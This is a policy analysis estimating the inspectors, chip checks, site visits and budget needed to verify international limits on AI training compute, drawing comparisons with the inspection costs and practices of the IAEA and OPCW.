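The results range from one inspector to 2,800, almost entirely because the assumed size of the violation varies. For 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Shavit's formula gives 155,000 checks to catch a 10^25 run, 33 times Baker's higher figure of 4,650. Most of that gap arises because Shavit wants to catch the run within 30 days, while Baker allows a year, which cuts the number of checks by a factor of 12. Another factor of 2.6 comes from the size of the violation. A 10^25 run that lasts 30 days uses about 3,900 H100s, while Baker's smaller violation uses 10,000. The remaining 5 percent comes from the chance that a chip in the run has saved no fingerprint.

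Baker's two violations are training runs of about 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The lower one is close to the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny, and the higher one is above the 10^27 FLOP at which some proposals would ban training. Baker based the range on PaLM, a 2022 language model trained on about 6,000 chips for two months. A handful of people could do the sampling for limits that high. Enforcing the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would take ten times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021, even at the optimistic rate of 1,000 checks each.

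The current stock could be 22 to 57 million H100-equivalents, which would mean between 168,000 and 436,000 checks for a 10^25 run. Shavit rated the H100 by its speed with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI reports that major labs now also train with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast. A cheat who trained that way would need about half as many chips, so inspectors would need about twice as many checks. However, real training runs never keep every chip at full speed, which lowers the number of checks needed.

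Shavit imagined a future with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That equals 30 million H100-equivalents, which the world has probably passed this year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. For a fixed training limit, the number of checks rises at the same rate as the stock.

Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of how many inspectors would be needed. Avellar and Grunewald detail the steps of an on-site chip check, but they consider such visits too labor-intensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They are writing about the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on a small budget. An international agency with its own funding might decide differently.

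Remote checks are closer than they were in 2023. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. That could replace many of the checks on whether chips are where the host says they are. It would not show what a chip has computed, which is the purpose of Shavit's fingerprints. The fingerprinting software was only a proposal, and Shavit warned that many of the chips already sold, then numbering in the hundreds of thousands, lacked the security features to run it.

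### Why inspectors cannot bunch their checks

The formulas give the number of chips to check, but inspectors have to travel to the buildings that house them. The sampling rule would no longer hold if inspectors visited only a few sites and checked many chips at each, though that would be more convenient.

A 10^25 run that lasts 30 days needs about 3,900 H100-equivalents, which would fit in one site of 10,000. Suppose there are 2,000 such sites and the operator of one is cheating. Spreading 283,000 checks a year evenly over the world's chips means about six checks a month at each site. Six are enough because more than a third of the chips at the cheater's site took part in the run. If the inspectors instead checked 60 chips at each of 200 sites a month, they would do the same number of checks but have only a one-in-ten chance of visiting that site. A 90 percent chance would require visiting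 1,800 sites every month, or about 22,000 visits a year, more than seven times the IAEA's 2,900.

A higher training limit solves most of this problem. A 10^27 FLOP training run would occupy 39 sites of 10,000 chips each for 30 days. The sampling rule works for sites as well as chips, so if 39 of 2,000 sites were hosting such a run, inspectors would need to visit about 117 sites a month, or 1,400 a year.

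For low limits, owners could instead ship the selected chips to a laboratory, so that the sample could be drawn from every site in the world without any visits. Shavit expected that security-conscious operators might prefer this because it keeps inspectors out of their buildings. The cost would shift from travel to shipping and spare chips.

### When the sample proves nothing

The sampling rule works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips, can reach any chip on it, and will detect a violation when they check a chip involved in it. They can't assume that any of these conditions holds.

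Checking a random sample of declared chips cannot reveal chips missing from the declaration. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If China left 660,000 off its declaration, those chips could complete a 10^25 run in about four hours and a 10^27 run in under 18 days, and no number of checks on the declared chips would find them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar point about small secret data centers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty to encourage China to declare its smuggled chips.

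Nuclear inspectors have had this problem. According to Baker, no state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But the same system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, most famously in Iraq. For declared data centers, Baker proposes a separate search for chips that are not on the list. Inspectors would count chips, look for hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody moves chips out before they can be found.

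Existing records would not be enough to build the list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export filings show the total companies have shipped, but not what is at a site now. Only one group of foreign data centers, those the United States has approved in advance, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Hosts must not be able to influence which chips are inspected. If they learned the selected serial numbers early, they could clean up or swap those chips. They could also claim that a selected chip had just left for another site, so Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep each chip for a minimum time before shipping it elsewhere.

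Exemptions are a bigger problem, because the 90 percent chance of detection would apply only to the chips that inspectors can sample. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt from logging, at least at first, because AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and nobody can reliably tell the uses apart. A state might also want to keep inspectors out of its military data centers. One exempt site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 28 hours.

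If a check detects a chip involved in a violation only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many checks, so the 45 in the first example would become 91. If the check cannot detect the violation at all, no number of checks is enough. For example, reading serial numbers would find dummy and missing chips but not a forbidden run.

Dummy servers can fool a careless inspector. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs, examine the stickers for tampering and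 check the credentials of everyone who accompanies them. A stronger but slower check would be to switch the chip on and have it prove its identity with its built-in secret key.

Checks can also raise false alarms. If operators replace 0.45 percent of their chips each year and update the list every six months, about 0.11 percent of the entries will be out of date at any given time. Inspectors making 283,000 checks a year would find about 320 innocent mismatches. If each took one inspector a week to resolve, they would keep about seven inspectors busy all year.

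## What does the IAEA's inspection work cost?

Both workload estimates give the number of inspectors and checks, but not their cost. The IAEA is the best guide to cost because it has inspected nuclear sites for decades and publishes its spending and activity. In 2023 it had about €190 million for safeguards, and its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field. That is about €13,300 per field day, although most of the money pays for work done elsewhere.

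### What the inspectors did

In 2023 the IAEA employed 848 safeguards staff and carried out 3,136 "in-field verifications" at 1,367 sites, according to its summary of that year's safeguards work. According to an IAEA brochure, these verifications include ordinary inspections, design information verifications and complementary accesses, in which inspectors visit other places to look for undeclared activity.

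The 1,367 sites include many "locations outside facilities", places such as university laboratories that hold small amounts of nuclear material. Baker counted roughly 700 nuclear facilities under safeguards, so about half of the sites are probably locations outside facilities.

The average site had 2.3 visits in 2023, which took 10.5 field days in total. Each visit took an average of 4.6 field days, equivalent to two inspectors working for a little over two days.

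The number of visits has changed little since. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 at over 1,300 sites in 2024, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 for 2025, across 191 states. Inspectors checked over 24,000 seals in 2025, down from 26,000 in 2023, but the agency bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images, up from 1,768.

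According to the IAEA brochure, the agency has a core group of over 275 inspectors. If they did all the fieldwork, they averaged about 52 days each in the field per year. The rest of their working year presumably goes to planning, training, writing up visits and evaluating states' declarations.

That is only half the 100 days on site that the estimate for chip inspectors allowed. At 52 days a year, an inspector would have to check 19 chips a day, instead of ten, to reach the 1,000 a year that Shavit assumed. Inspectors who could each open only three servers a day would check about 156 a year, so Shavit's 232,000 checks would need nearly 1,500 inspectors instead of 770. The assumed 1,000 a year also seems too high compared with Baker's figures for nuclear inspections. Baker put the IAEA's work at about 165,000 items a year, or 600 per inspector, but guessed most of that total.

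### Where the money goes

The IAEA sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, the same as in 2025 (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). This is 39 percent of the agency's regular operating budget, which comes almost entirely from member states' compulsory dues.

In 2023, voluntary contributions added €28 million to the IAEA's regular safeguards budget of €162 million. For 2026, the agency lists €40.2 million of verification work and €11.1 million of capital spending that the regular budget does not cover. It will have to ask donors for both, so these figures are fundraising goals, not income.

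The budget divides the €171.4 million by type of work:

| Work | € million, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections and evaluate states | 68.6 | 40% |
| Instruments, including cameras and seals | 25.0 | 15% |
| Information technology and security | 18.2 | 11% |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 11% |
| Analysis of declarations, satellite images and other information | 14.4 | 8% |
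| Laboratory analysis of samples | 12.6 | 7% |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 | 6% |
| Iran nuclear deal and readiness for North Korea | 3.2 | 2% |
| Special projects | 1.9 | 1% |

The inspection divisions get 40 percent, and even they do a good deal of their work at headquarters.

The IAEA breaks down spending on staff, travel and equipment only for the whole agency, which also promotes nuclear medicine and reactor safety. Salaries and benefits make up 74 percent of its regular operating budget, and travel and equipment about 4 percent each. The safeguards department probably spends a larger share on travel and equipment than the other departments. Travel must still be a small part of the cost of inspections, because the whole agency's 2026 travel budget is €18.2 million, which would be about €1,270 per field day even if safeguards inspectors spent all of it.

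The IAEA's laboratory work cost about €12,600 per sample in 2025, when the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and had a laboratory budget of €12.6 million. Inspectors of data centers would have no dust or uranium to send to a laboratory. But if they re-ran some of the declared computing jobs, they would need a trusted data center of their own, which could easily cost more than the IAEA's laboratory work.

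The budget also leaves out a lot of help from member states. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a network of 26 qualified laboratories run by governments and the European Commission, as well as surveillance cameras supplied by national authorities. National authorities also keep the records of nuclear material that inspectors later check. No country has an equivalent office for AI chips, and somebody would have to pay for one in each member state.

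### The cost of a field day

Dividing the 2023 budget by the activity of that year gives these averages:

| 2023 average | Regular budget only (€162 million) | With voluntary money (€190 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Per field day | €11,300 | €13,300 |
| Per in-field verification | €51,700 | €60,600 |
| Per site | €118,500 | €139,000 |

The 2026 regular budget works out to about €12,000 per field day, if the number of field days is still about what it was in 2023. For 2025, the regular budget works out to at least €57,000 for each of nearly 3,000 verifications.

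These averages overstate the price of one more day of inspection. An extra day in the field adds an inspector's time, a hotel bill and perhaps a flight, but it does not require another laboratory or computer system. The three inspection divisions cost about €4,800 per field day, which is closer to the price of an extra day but still too high because it includes their desk work. A government adding AI inspections to an existing agency might therefore budget about €5,000 a day. A new agency would also have to build support such as laboratories and computer systems, so €12,000 or €13,000 a day is a better guide.

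Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said in an IAEA news release that inspectors had spent over 14,000 "calendar days" at nuclear sites in 2023. This total probably includes weekends and rest days during trips, since the agency counts calendar days rather than working days. It may also include travel, although days "at" a site would literally exclude the flight from Vienna. The average of 4.6 days per visit also seems long for inspection alone if half of the sites are small.

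If a third of the 14,302 days went on travel and rest, inspectors worked about 9,500 days on site, and each of those cost €17,000 from the regular budget instead of €11,300. The safest way to apply the IAEA's average to data centers is to multiply it by inspector-days that include travel. The team of four who spend three days at a site and a day flying each way would use 20 inspector-days, which cost about €226,000 at the 2023 regular-budget rate. Counting only the 12 days on site would give €136,000, which could be much too low.

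### Large plants, small sites and Iran

The cost per site varies widely around the average of €118,500. If ten inspectors spend 14 days on the yearly inventory at a large nuclear plant, they use 140 field days, more than 13 times the average for a whole year at one site. Fifty such inventories would take up about half of the IAEA's field days and leave the other 1,300 or so sites with five or six days each. At a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium, one inspector might finish in an afternoon.

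The IAEA deliberately spends more effort on some states than others. For many states, it now works out every route the government could take to obtain material for a bomb, and how long each would take. It classes a route of two years or less as "near term". Checks are more frequent and more intensive for short routes and for those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the plants that produce them. By contrast, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in mid-2025 had a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. In 13 of those states, an old version of the protocol suspends the agency's right to carry out any checks.

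The most demanding sites are reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. At Rokkasho in Japan, the IAEA helps run an on-site laboratory so that samples do not have to travel to Austria. Next to it, Japan is building J-MOX, a factory that will make reactor fuel from plutonium. J-MOX has not handled any plutonium yet, and its builders do not expect to finish the main building until early 2028. The IAEA's plans for 2026 already include €3.4 million of capital spending and €0.8 million of operating spending on the factory, which together are about 35 times what the agency spends on an average site in a year. Members' dues cover only €1 million of the capital spending.

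Iran shows how much it can cost to inspect one distrusted state. The IAEA's 2026 budget includes €10.5 million for ordinary safeguards there, about 15 percent of the money for the three inspection divisions. The two divisions that do not cover Iran each get less than twice that amount for all their states. The IAEA lists another €7 million for monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Two thirds of that depends on donors. The planned total is about €17.4 million a year, not counting any share of the cost of instruments, laboratories and satellite images.

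War can disrupt plans like these. In a June statement to the agency's board, the head of the IAEA (2026) described threats to nuclear facilities in Iran and the Gulf and said the conflict had harmed the safeguards regime. An inspectorate that loses access to a country still has to keep staff, because it may need to return at short notice. The IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea, but in 2026 it plans to spend €0.9 million from its regular budget and €0.3 million from donors on staying ready to return.

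An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably be closer to the Iran deal than to safeguards in a country like Switzerland. The two governments would accept specific limits because they distrusted each other, and each would want the other closely monitored. A budget based on the IAEA's average site could therefore be far too small.

### What carries over to data centers

AI inspections would be concentrated in different countries from the IAEA's. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, let the IAEA inspect only selected sites under voluntary offers. The 2026 budget gives the inspection divisions about €1.5 million for work in all five, roughly 2 percent of their money, and lists another €1.4 million that donors would have to provide. The United States and China have more than 80 percent of the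 AI computing capacity sold since 2022, so the IAEA's accounts contain very little evidence on what it would cost to inspect the two countries that matter most for AI. Costs might be lower because AI sites are clustered and headquarters would have only a few states to evaluate, or higher because both governments would have the means to contest every demand for access.

Nuclear inspectors have a lot of physical evidence to work with. They can measure a material's radiation with portable instruments, and surface swabs can reveal material or activities that a state never declared. Georgia Tech's account of the inspectors' toolkit also lists airborne particles such as xenon, which can indicate nuclear activity. Chips leave no comparable traces. Inspectors cannot tell from an empty data hall whether it held 10,000 processors last month, and a processor used in a forbidden training run looks the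 same as any other.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one way, because they can be counted individually, and each has its own serial number and often a secret key. Much of the material at a reprocessing or enrichment plant is liquid, powder or gas, so the IAEA has to compare the declared amounts with its own measurements and judge statistically whether a gap is a measurement error or a theft. A chip count has no such measurement error, so a shortfall means that chips are missing, provided that the inspector can tell real chips from dummies.

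The IAEA issues protective equipment to staff who visit nuclear sites and runs a laboratory that checks returning instruments for contamination. An AI inspectorate could do without both, because its inspectors would not need protection from radiation at data centers.

Seals and cameras save the IAEA many trips because nuclear material can stay in place for years. In 2023 the agency maintained 1,376 cameras and received data remotely from 165 sites. By the end of 2024 it had installed laser curtains at five sites. These detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each container of used fuel. A laser curtain would raise constant alarms in a working data hall, which technicians enter every day, but it could work well for a locked storeroom of retired chips.

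Software may be more useful in the data halls. The IAEA has approved a program that uses deep learning to review surveillance images at seven sites in Canada, and it reports that the program saves inspectors a substantial amount of time. A similar program could pick out the moments when somebody carries a server through a loading dock, which happens much less often than a technician walking past a rack.

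Replacing chips would add work that nuclear inspectors rarely have. If operators replace their chips every five years, a fifth of the entries on the list change annually, more than 40 times as many as the 0.45 percent that change because of faults. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the old chips were destroyed, or track them to their next owner.

The biggest difference between inspecting nuclear sites and AI data centers is how quickly the monitored activity can be completed. IAEA planners can treat a two-year route to a bomb as urgent and still rely on a few visits a year, at least for material that takes a long time to turn into a weapon. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. To be on site at least once during every such run, inspectors would have to visit about 30 times a year, 13 times as often as the IAEA visits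 its average site. Logs on the chips, such as Shavit's fingerprints, would let inspectors come less often because the logs remain after the run ends. Without logs, the IAEA's ratio of visits to sites can't be used to estimate how many visits data centers would need.

An interruption would also affect nuclear and data center inspections differently. According to the Georgia Tech account, nuclear inspectors who lose access lose the chain of evidence from seals and cameras, and they cannot simply resume it later. After a gap at a data center, inspectors could count the chips again and compare them with the old list, but they could not recover what the chips had computed in the meantime if the operator had wiped or altered the logs.

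The IAEA's safeguards department has about two other employees for every inspector in its core group. An AI inspectorate would need almost the same proportion of support staff, though with fewer chemists and more people to handle chip records. At the IAEA's ratio, Shavit's 232 inspectors would need about 480 other employees.

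## What do the OPCW's chemical industry inspections cost?

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and approval for 210 inspections of civilian chemical plants. That is about €158,000 per inspection, roughly three times the IAEA's average per visit. Most of the money pays for staff and preparation that the agency would need even if it visited fewer plants. One more inspection probably costs less than €40,000.

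In some ways, chemical plants are a better comparison for data centers than nuclear sites. There are thousands of them, and most belong to private companies that want to keep their processes secret from competitors. Equipment that makes pesticides can sometimes make ingredients for nerve agents, much as the same AI chips can train a model or serve its users. Under Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare these plants, and the OPCW visits a sample of them each year to check the declarations, in what are known as Article VI inspections.

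The comparison is weaker for evidence, because chemical production, unlike computing, leaves residues that inspectors can sample, and chemical reactors are much harder to move than servers.

### How the Convention limits a visit

The Convention sorts plants by how dangerous their products are. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons such as sarin and their closest ingredients, which a few laboratories make in small amounts for purposes such as research. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry; manufacturers use one of them, phosgene, to make plastics. The largest group, "other chemical production facilities", consists of ordinary plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

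The inspection counts in the table below come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and the time limits and notice periods come from the Convention. The site counts are rough and date from before the pandemic.

| Type of plant | Inspections in 2025 | Sites open to inspection | Average wait between visits | Longest visit | Shortest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
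| Schedule 1 | 11 | About 30 | 2 to 3 years | No general limit | Varies |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | About 200 | 4 years | 96 hours | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | About 400 | 40 years | 24 hours | 120 hours |
| Other chemical plants | 130 | About 4,300 | 33 years | 24 hours | 120 hours |
| All | 200 | About 4,900 | 25 years | | |

The hour limits cover only the time that inspectors have access to the site, not the briefings before and after the visit. The two sides can agree to extend the limits. Teams usually have a few people. If three inspectors each spend a day flying out, a day on briefings, a day at the plant, a day on their preliminary findings and a day flying home, a 24-hour inspection uses 15 inspector-days, only three of them at the plant.

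The OPCW saves some of that time by sending one team to two plants on the same trip, which it calls sequential inspections. On the same assumptions, two separate trips take 30 inspector-days, while a combined trip takes 24 and needs three fewer return flights. The proportional saving is smaller than for the neighboring data centers described earlier because each host still needs its own briefings and report.

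These limits would restrict inspectors too much at most data centers. Five days' notice gives a dishonest host time to move servers in or out, and a day on site might be too short. Catching a host that has replaced 5 percent of its servers with dummies would take 45 checks, which is five days' work for three inspectors who each open three servers a day. They could finish within 24 hours only if they could trust a quicker check, such as a test of each chip's secret key.

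### How the OPCW chooses plants

A chemical plant can expect an OPCW inspection about once every 25 years, while IAEA inspectors visit the average nuclear site more than twice a year and take an inventory at most major facilities annually. The IAEA has to keep returning to the same sites because it tries to account for all the declared material, whereas the OPCW relies on the chance that any plant could be inspected next.

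A site's chance of being inspected varies with the risk. The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 sites mainly by the danger of the chemical, the features of the plant and what the plant does with the chemical. It picks Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants at random by computer, giving weight to what it knows about each site and to a fair spread of inspections between countries. Each of these sites can receive at most two inspections a year.

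States also negotiated a limit on how many inspections each must accept. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants together, a state's yearly maximum is three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower, so a state with 1,000 such plants receives at most 20 inspections of them a year. The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 states.

The same rule would work badly for AI because the sites are concentrated in so few countries. If 200 of the world's largest data centers were in the United States, the rule would allow 13 inspections there a year, or one per site every 15 years. Inspectors who came that rarely would have to rely almost entirely on logs and cameras that the host could not alter.

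As with chips, sampling plants works better against widespread cheating. If 50 of the 4,900 chemical plants were breaking the rules and the OPCW chose all its sites purely at random, its 200 inspections a year would have an 87 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. If only one plant were cheating, the chance would be 4 percent.

### The number of inspections and the budget

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 Article VI inspections a year. It carried out only 80 in 2021 and 160 in 2022, according to its 2024–2025 budget (OPCW, 2023). In that budget, member states set a temporary target of 200 inspections for 2024 and 200 for 2025, and expected to return to 241 in 2026. Instead, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its next two-year budget.

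The OPCW's total budget for 2026 is €82.9 million. Of this, €33.2 million (40 percent) is for verification, €47.5 million is for administration, international cooperation and other costs, and €2.2 million is for special funds for security and work in Syria.

| Year | Article VI inspections in the budget | Verification budget (€ million) | Verification budget per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200 | 32.8 | €164,000 |
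| 2025 | 200 | 33.9 | €169,000 |
| 2026 | 210 | 33.2 | €158,000 |
| 2027 (preliminary) | 241 | 34.2 | €142,000 |

The last column overstates what the OPCW spends on an industry inspection because the verification budget also pays for much other work. Between October 2025 and March 2026, inspectors made seven visits to sites in China where Japan had abandoned chemical weapons. They also checked old chemical weapons in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States, and inspected converted weapons factories in Russia and Iraq. The agency also has to keep teams ready to investigate alleged chemical attacks.

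Training takes up much of the inspectors' time. Over the same five months, 53 inspectors spent 984 days on courses, an average of about 19 days each. The OPCW carried out 91 industry inspections in that period. If each had taken three inspectors one day, the total time on site would have been 273 inspector-days, less than a third of the time spent on training. Some inspections lasted longer, so the real gap is smaller.

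For a new inspectorate, however, €158,000 could be too low, because it leaves out most of the costs of running an agency, including its headquarters, legal advice and recruitment. Dividing the whole 2026 budget by 210 gives about €395,000, which is too high because it includes the OPCW's work training emergency workers and helping governments write laws.

The OPCW and the IAEA appear to differ much less in cost per inspector-day than in cost per visit. If an OPCW visit takes 15 inspector-days including travel, its €158,000 cost comes to about €10,600 a day, compared with the IAEA's €11,300 per field day. Part of the similarity is coincidence, because the 15 days are an assumption and the €158,000 also covers other work. But the comparison suggests that chemical inspections cost more per visit largely because each one takes more inspector-days.

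### What one more inspection costs

Member states have endorsed more use of "standard costing", meaning set prices for common activities, but their budget decision for 2026–2027 gives no price for an inspection. The OPCW plans 31 more inspections in 2027 than in 2026, and its verification budget rises by about €963,000. If the whole increase paid for the extra inspections, each would cost roughly €31,000.

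Some of the increase probably covers pay rises and higher prices, which would make the true figure lower. Verification spending rose by even more, about €1.07 million, between the 2024 and 2025 budgets, although the planned number of inspections stayed at 200. But the OPCW may be planning less of some other verification work in 2027, which would hide part of the cost of the extra inspections.

The drop in inspections during the pandemic allows another estimate of the cost per inspection. The OPCW carried out 161 fewer industry inspections in 2021 than in a normal year and had a cash surplus of €5.9 million. If the entire surplus had come from canceled inspections, each cancellation would have saved about €37,000. Late payments from member states also contributed to the surplus, so this figure should be too high. However, it leaves out some travel savings, because the OPCW (2020) had already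 moved part of the inspectors' 2021 travel budget into a separate fund.

Both estimates are rough, but well below €158,000. As at the IAEA, an extra visit costs far less than the average one, so the average depends heavily on how many visits share the fixed costs. The OPCW's 2027 verification budget is larger than its 2026 one, but works out to €16,000 less per inspection.

### The dispute over 241 inspections

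India objected when the draft budget for 2026 included only 210 inspections. In a statement to the agency's Executive Council, *Draft Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026-2027*, India argued that the OPCW could afford 241 under zero nominal growth, a policy of holding the budget flat in cash terms. It pointed out that member states had agreed in 2023 to return to 241, and said that this would restore the old level and should not count as an increase.

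The budget figures support India's position on cost. At €31,000 each, the 31 missing inspections would have cost less than €1 million, or a little over 1 percent of the 2026 budget. The special fund for cybersecurity and building security alone received €1.75 million.

In a later statement to the full membership, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India accepted 210 inspections for 2026 but urged the agency to keep to 241 in 2027. It wanted savings in administration and suggested using leftover money from 2024 if funds ran short. Britain also wanted to return to 241. Its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* called industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention" and asked for adequate resources.

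The arguments for fewer inspections are mostly practical. The Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that travel costs were rising, security was worsening and several states had restrictions that made inspections harder. If this continued, the agency might not complete even the 210. More money would cover more expensive flights, but it would not reopen closed airspace or make a dangerous region safe.

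A flat budget also buys less each year as prices rise. The OPCW's 2022 budget allowed for a 1.3 percent rise in staff costs, but Dutch inflation that year was 11.6 percent. The agency withheld money for other expenses and left posts vacant to avoid overspending.

The OPCW's work in Syria requires many of the same skills as its industry inspections. More than 100 locations there may have been part of the former government's chemical weapons program, and OPCW teams visited only 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026. The 2026 budget includes €438,000 for a new Syria fund, which the Republic of Korea welcomed in its *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The same amount would pay for about 14 industry inspections. The OPCW expects to fund most of its Syrian work from donations.

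Cutting annual inspections from 241 to 210 does little harm to detection in any one year. With 4,900 sites, it lowers the average plant's chance of a visit from 4.9 to 4.3 percent. The better argument for 241 inspections is that repeated cuts would make a promise of inspection less credible, especially since the temporary reduction has already lasted longer than member states agreed.

Even the lower number is now in doubt. OPCW inspectors had completed 45 industry inspections in 2026 by early March, which was on schedule. But *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the agency was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December. She warned that operations could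 stop from January 1, according to *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (Kommersant, 2026).

The shortfall is about €21 million, more than 60 percent of the verification budget. India's plan to fall back on leftover money would not help much here, because most of that money has historically come from states that paid too late for the agency to spend it that year. It exists only if those states eventually pay.

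## How many inspector-days and how much money would a year of visits take?

A year of routine visits could take from 2,000 to 168,000 inspector-days, depending mainly on how many sites an agreement covers and how often inspectors return. IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, so the low estimate is a seventh of that and the high estimate is nearly twelve times as much. The visits would cost between €10 million and €2.2 billion a year.

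The calculation is one multiplication:

inspector-days per year = sites × visits per site × inspectors per team × (days on site + travel days)

For the earlier example of four inspectors, this gives 4 × (3 + 2) = 20 inspector-days. Travel belongs in the total because the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines field days as calendar days spent on inspections and similar checks "and on the associated travel and rest periods".

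### Three plans

The table covers three plans. Every row down to the one for days is an assumption. The two staffing rows use the IAEA's ratios of 52 field days a year per inspector and, according to the agency, about 870 safeguards staff for a core group of 275 inspectors.

| | 100-site plan | 300-site plan | 1,000-site plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to each site per year | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Inspectors per team | 4 | 4 | 6 |
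| Days on site + travel days | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Inspector-days per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 168,000 |
| Compared with IAEA fieldwork in 2023 | 14% | 84% | 12 times |
| Inspectors | 40 | 230 | 3,200 |
| All staff | 120 | 730 | 10,200 |

The 100-site plan covers about as many data centers as Epoch AI now lists. Three hundred is the upper limit on the number of sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 1,000 is within the 2023 estimate of the number of data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts.

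The 300-site plan needs almost exactly the same number of inspectors as Shavit's estimate of 232, but this is a coincidence. Shavit's estimate is based on the number of chips to check and leaves out travel, while this calculation is based on the number of visits and does not yet include how many chips a team could check on each one.

### How long an audit takes

Three days on site is a guess, but data center operators regularly inventory their own equipment, and some published times for this work show how much a team could do.

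According to a SecurityInformed article about Xerafy, which makes radio tags, auditing 10,000 pieces of equipment takes 50 hours with paper lists, 16 with barcodes and 4 with radio tags, which a scanner can read without a clear view of the label. AssetVue's *8 Reasons Why RFID Makes Sense for the Data Center*, also from a seller, puts a manual inventory at about an hour per rack, including corrections to the records, and a radio scan at under a minute.

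Customers report similar time savings. A Bank of America executive told TahawulTech that radio tags cut the audit of a whole data center from two weeks with barcodes to a day. RFID Journal's *Social Security Administration Tracks Data-Center Assets* (2013) describes a US government data center that used tags to check 13,000 items within hours.

The imaginary site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers. At the barcode speed above, one person could scan them all in 20 hours. AssetVue's figure of an hour per rack works out to 90 seconds per item if an ordinary rack holds 40 items, so the same site would take about 310 hours, or 39 inspector-days. The difference is probably the time spent resolving mismatches, which an inspectorate could not skip.

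A full initial count at the slower speed would take 11,700 inspector-days for 300 sites of this size, about as many as a year of visits under the 300-site plan, but it would be done only once.

Most of these figures are more than a decade old and come from rooms of ordinary servers, so they may not apply well to dense, liquid-cooled racks. They also measure only how fast someone can read labels, and a dummy server can carry a genuine label.

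Poor records would slow inspectors down even at honest sites. Intel's audits once took so long that the company checked only 10 percent of a data center's equipment each quarter and extrapolated, according to SecurityInformed. Its database held only 70 to 80 percent of the information it wanted, and its location records were worse. An inspector who picks a serial number from such a list may have to search for the machine. AI companies probably keep better records, since management software constantly reports on their servers, but nobody has published an error rate for them.

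### What four inspectors could check in three days

None of these audits involved opening a server. To reach a chip in a liquid-cooled server, a technician has to move the workload to another machine, shut the server down, disconnect the coolant lines and slide it out. The technician then has to reconnect everything and check for leaks. The rate assumed earlier, six servers a day for a pair of inspectors, allows 80 minutes per server, which could be too little for liquid-cooled ones.

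A four-person team has 12 inspector-days on site during a three-day visit. Briefings and the opening and closing meetings might take everyone half a day at the start and half a day at the end, or four inspector-days in total. Comparing the building with its floor plan could take two more, and watching the loading dock while the others work takes another two. That leaves four inspector-days for checking chips.

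In that time, the team could open 12 servers, which would give a 90 percent chance of catching a host only if at least 17 percent of the servers were dummies. If inspectors could instead connect a device to each server and have its chips prove their identity in about five minutes, they could check 384 servers and have the same chance of catching a host with only 0.6 percent dummies, a share about thirty times smaller.

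Catching dummies that make up 5 percent of a site's servers requires a sample of roughly 50. If the same team had to open all 50, it would be on site for about seven working days. With travel and a weekend, the visit would use 44 inspector-days instead of 20, and the 300-site plan would rise from 12,000 inspector-days to 26,400. Opening 500 servers would take about 167 inspector-days, more than the 140 that the yearly inventory at a large nuclear plant can take. Samples of several hundred are realistic only with the five-minute check.

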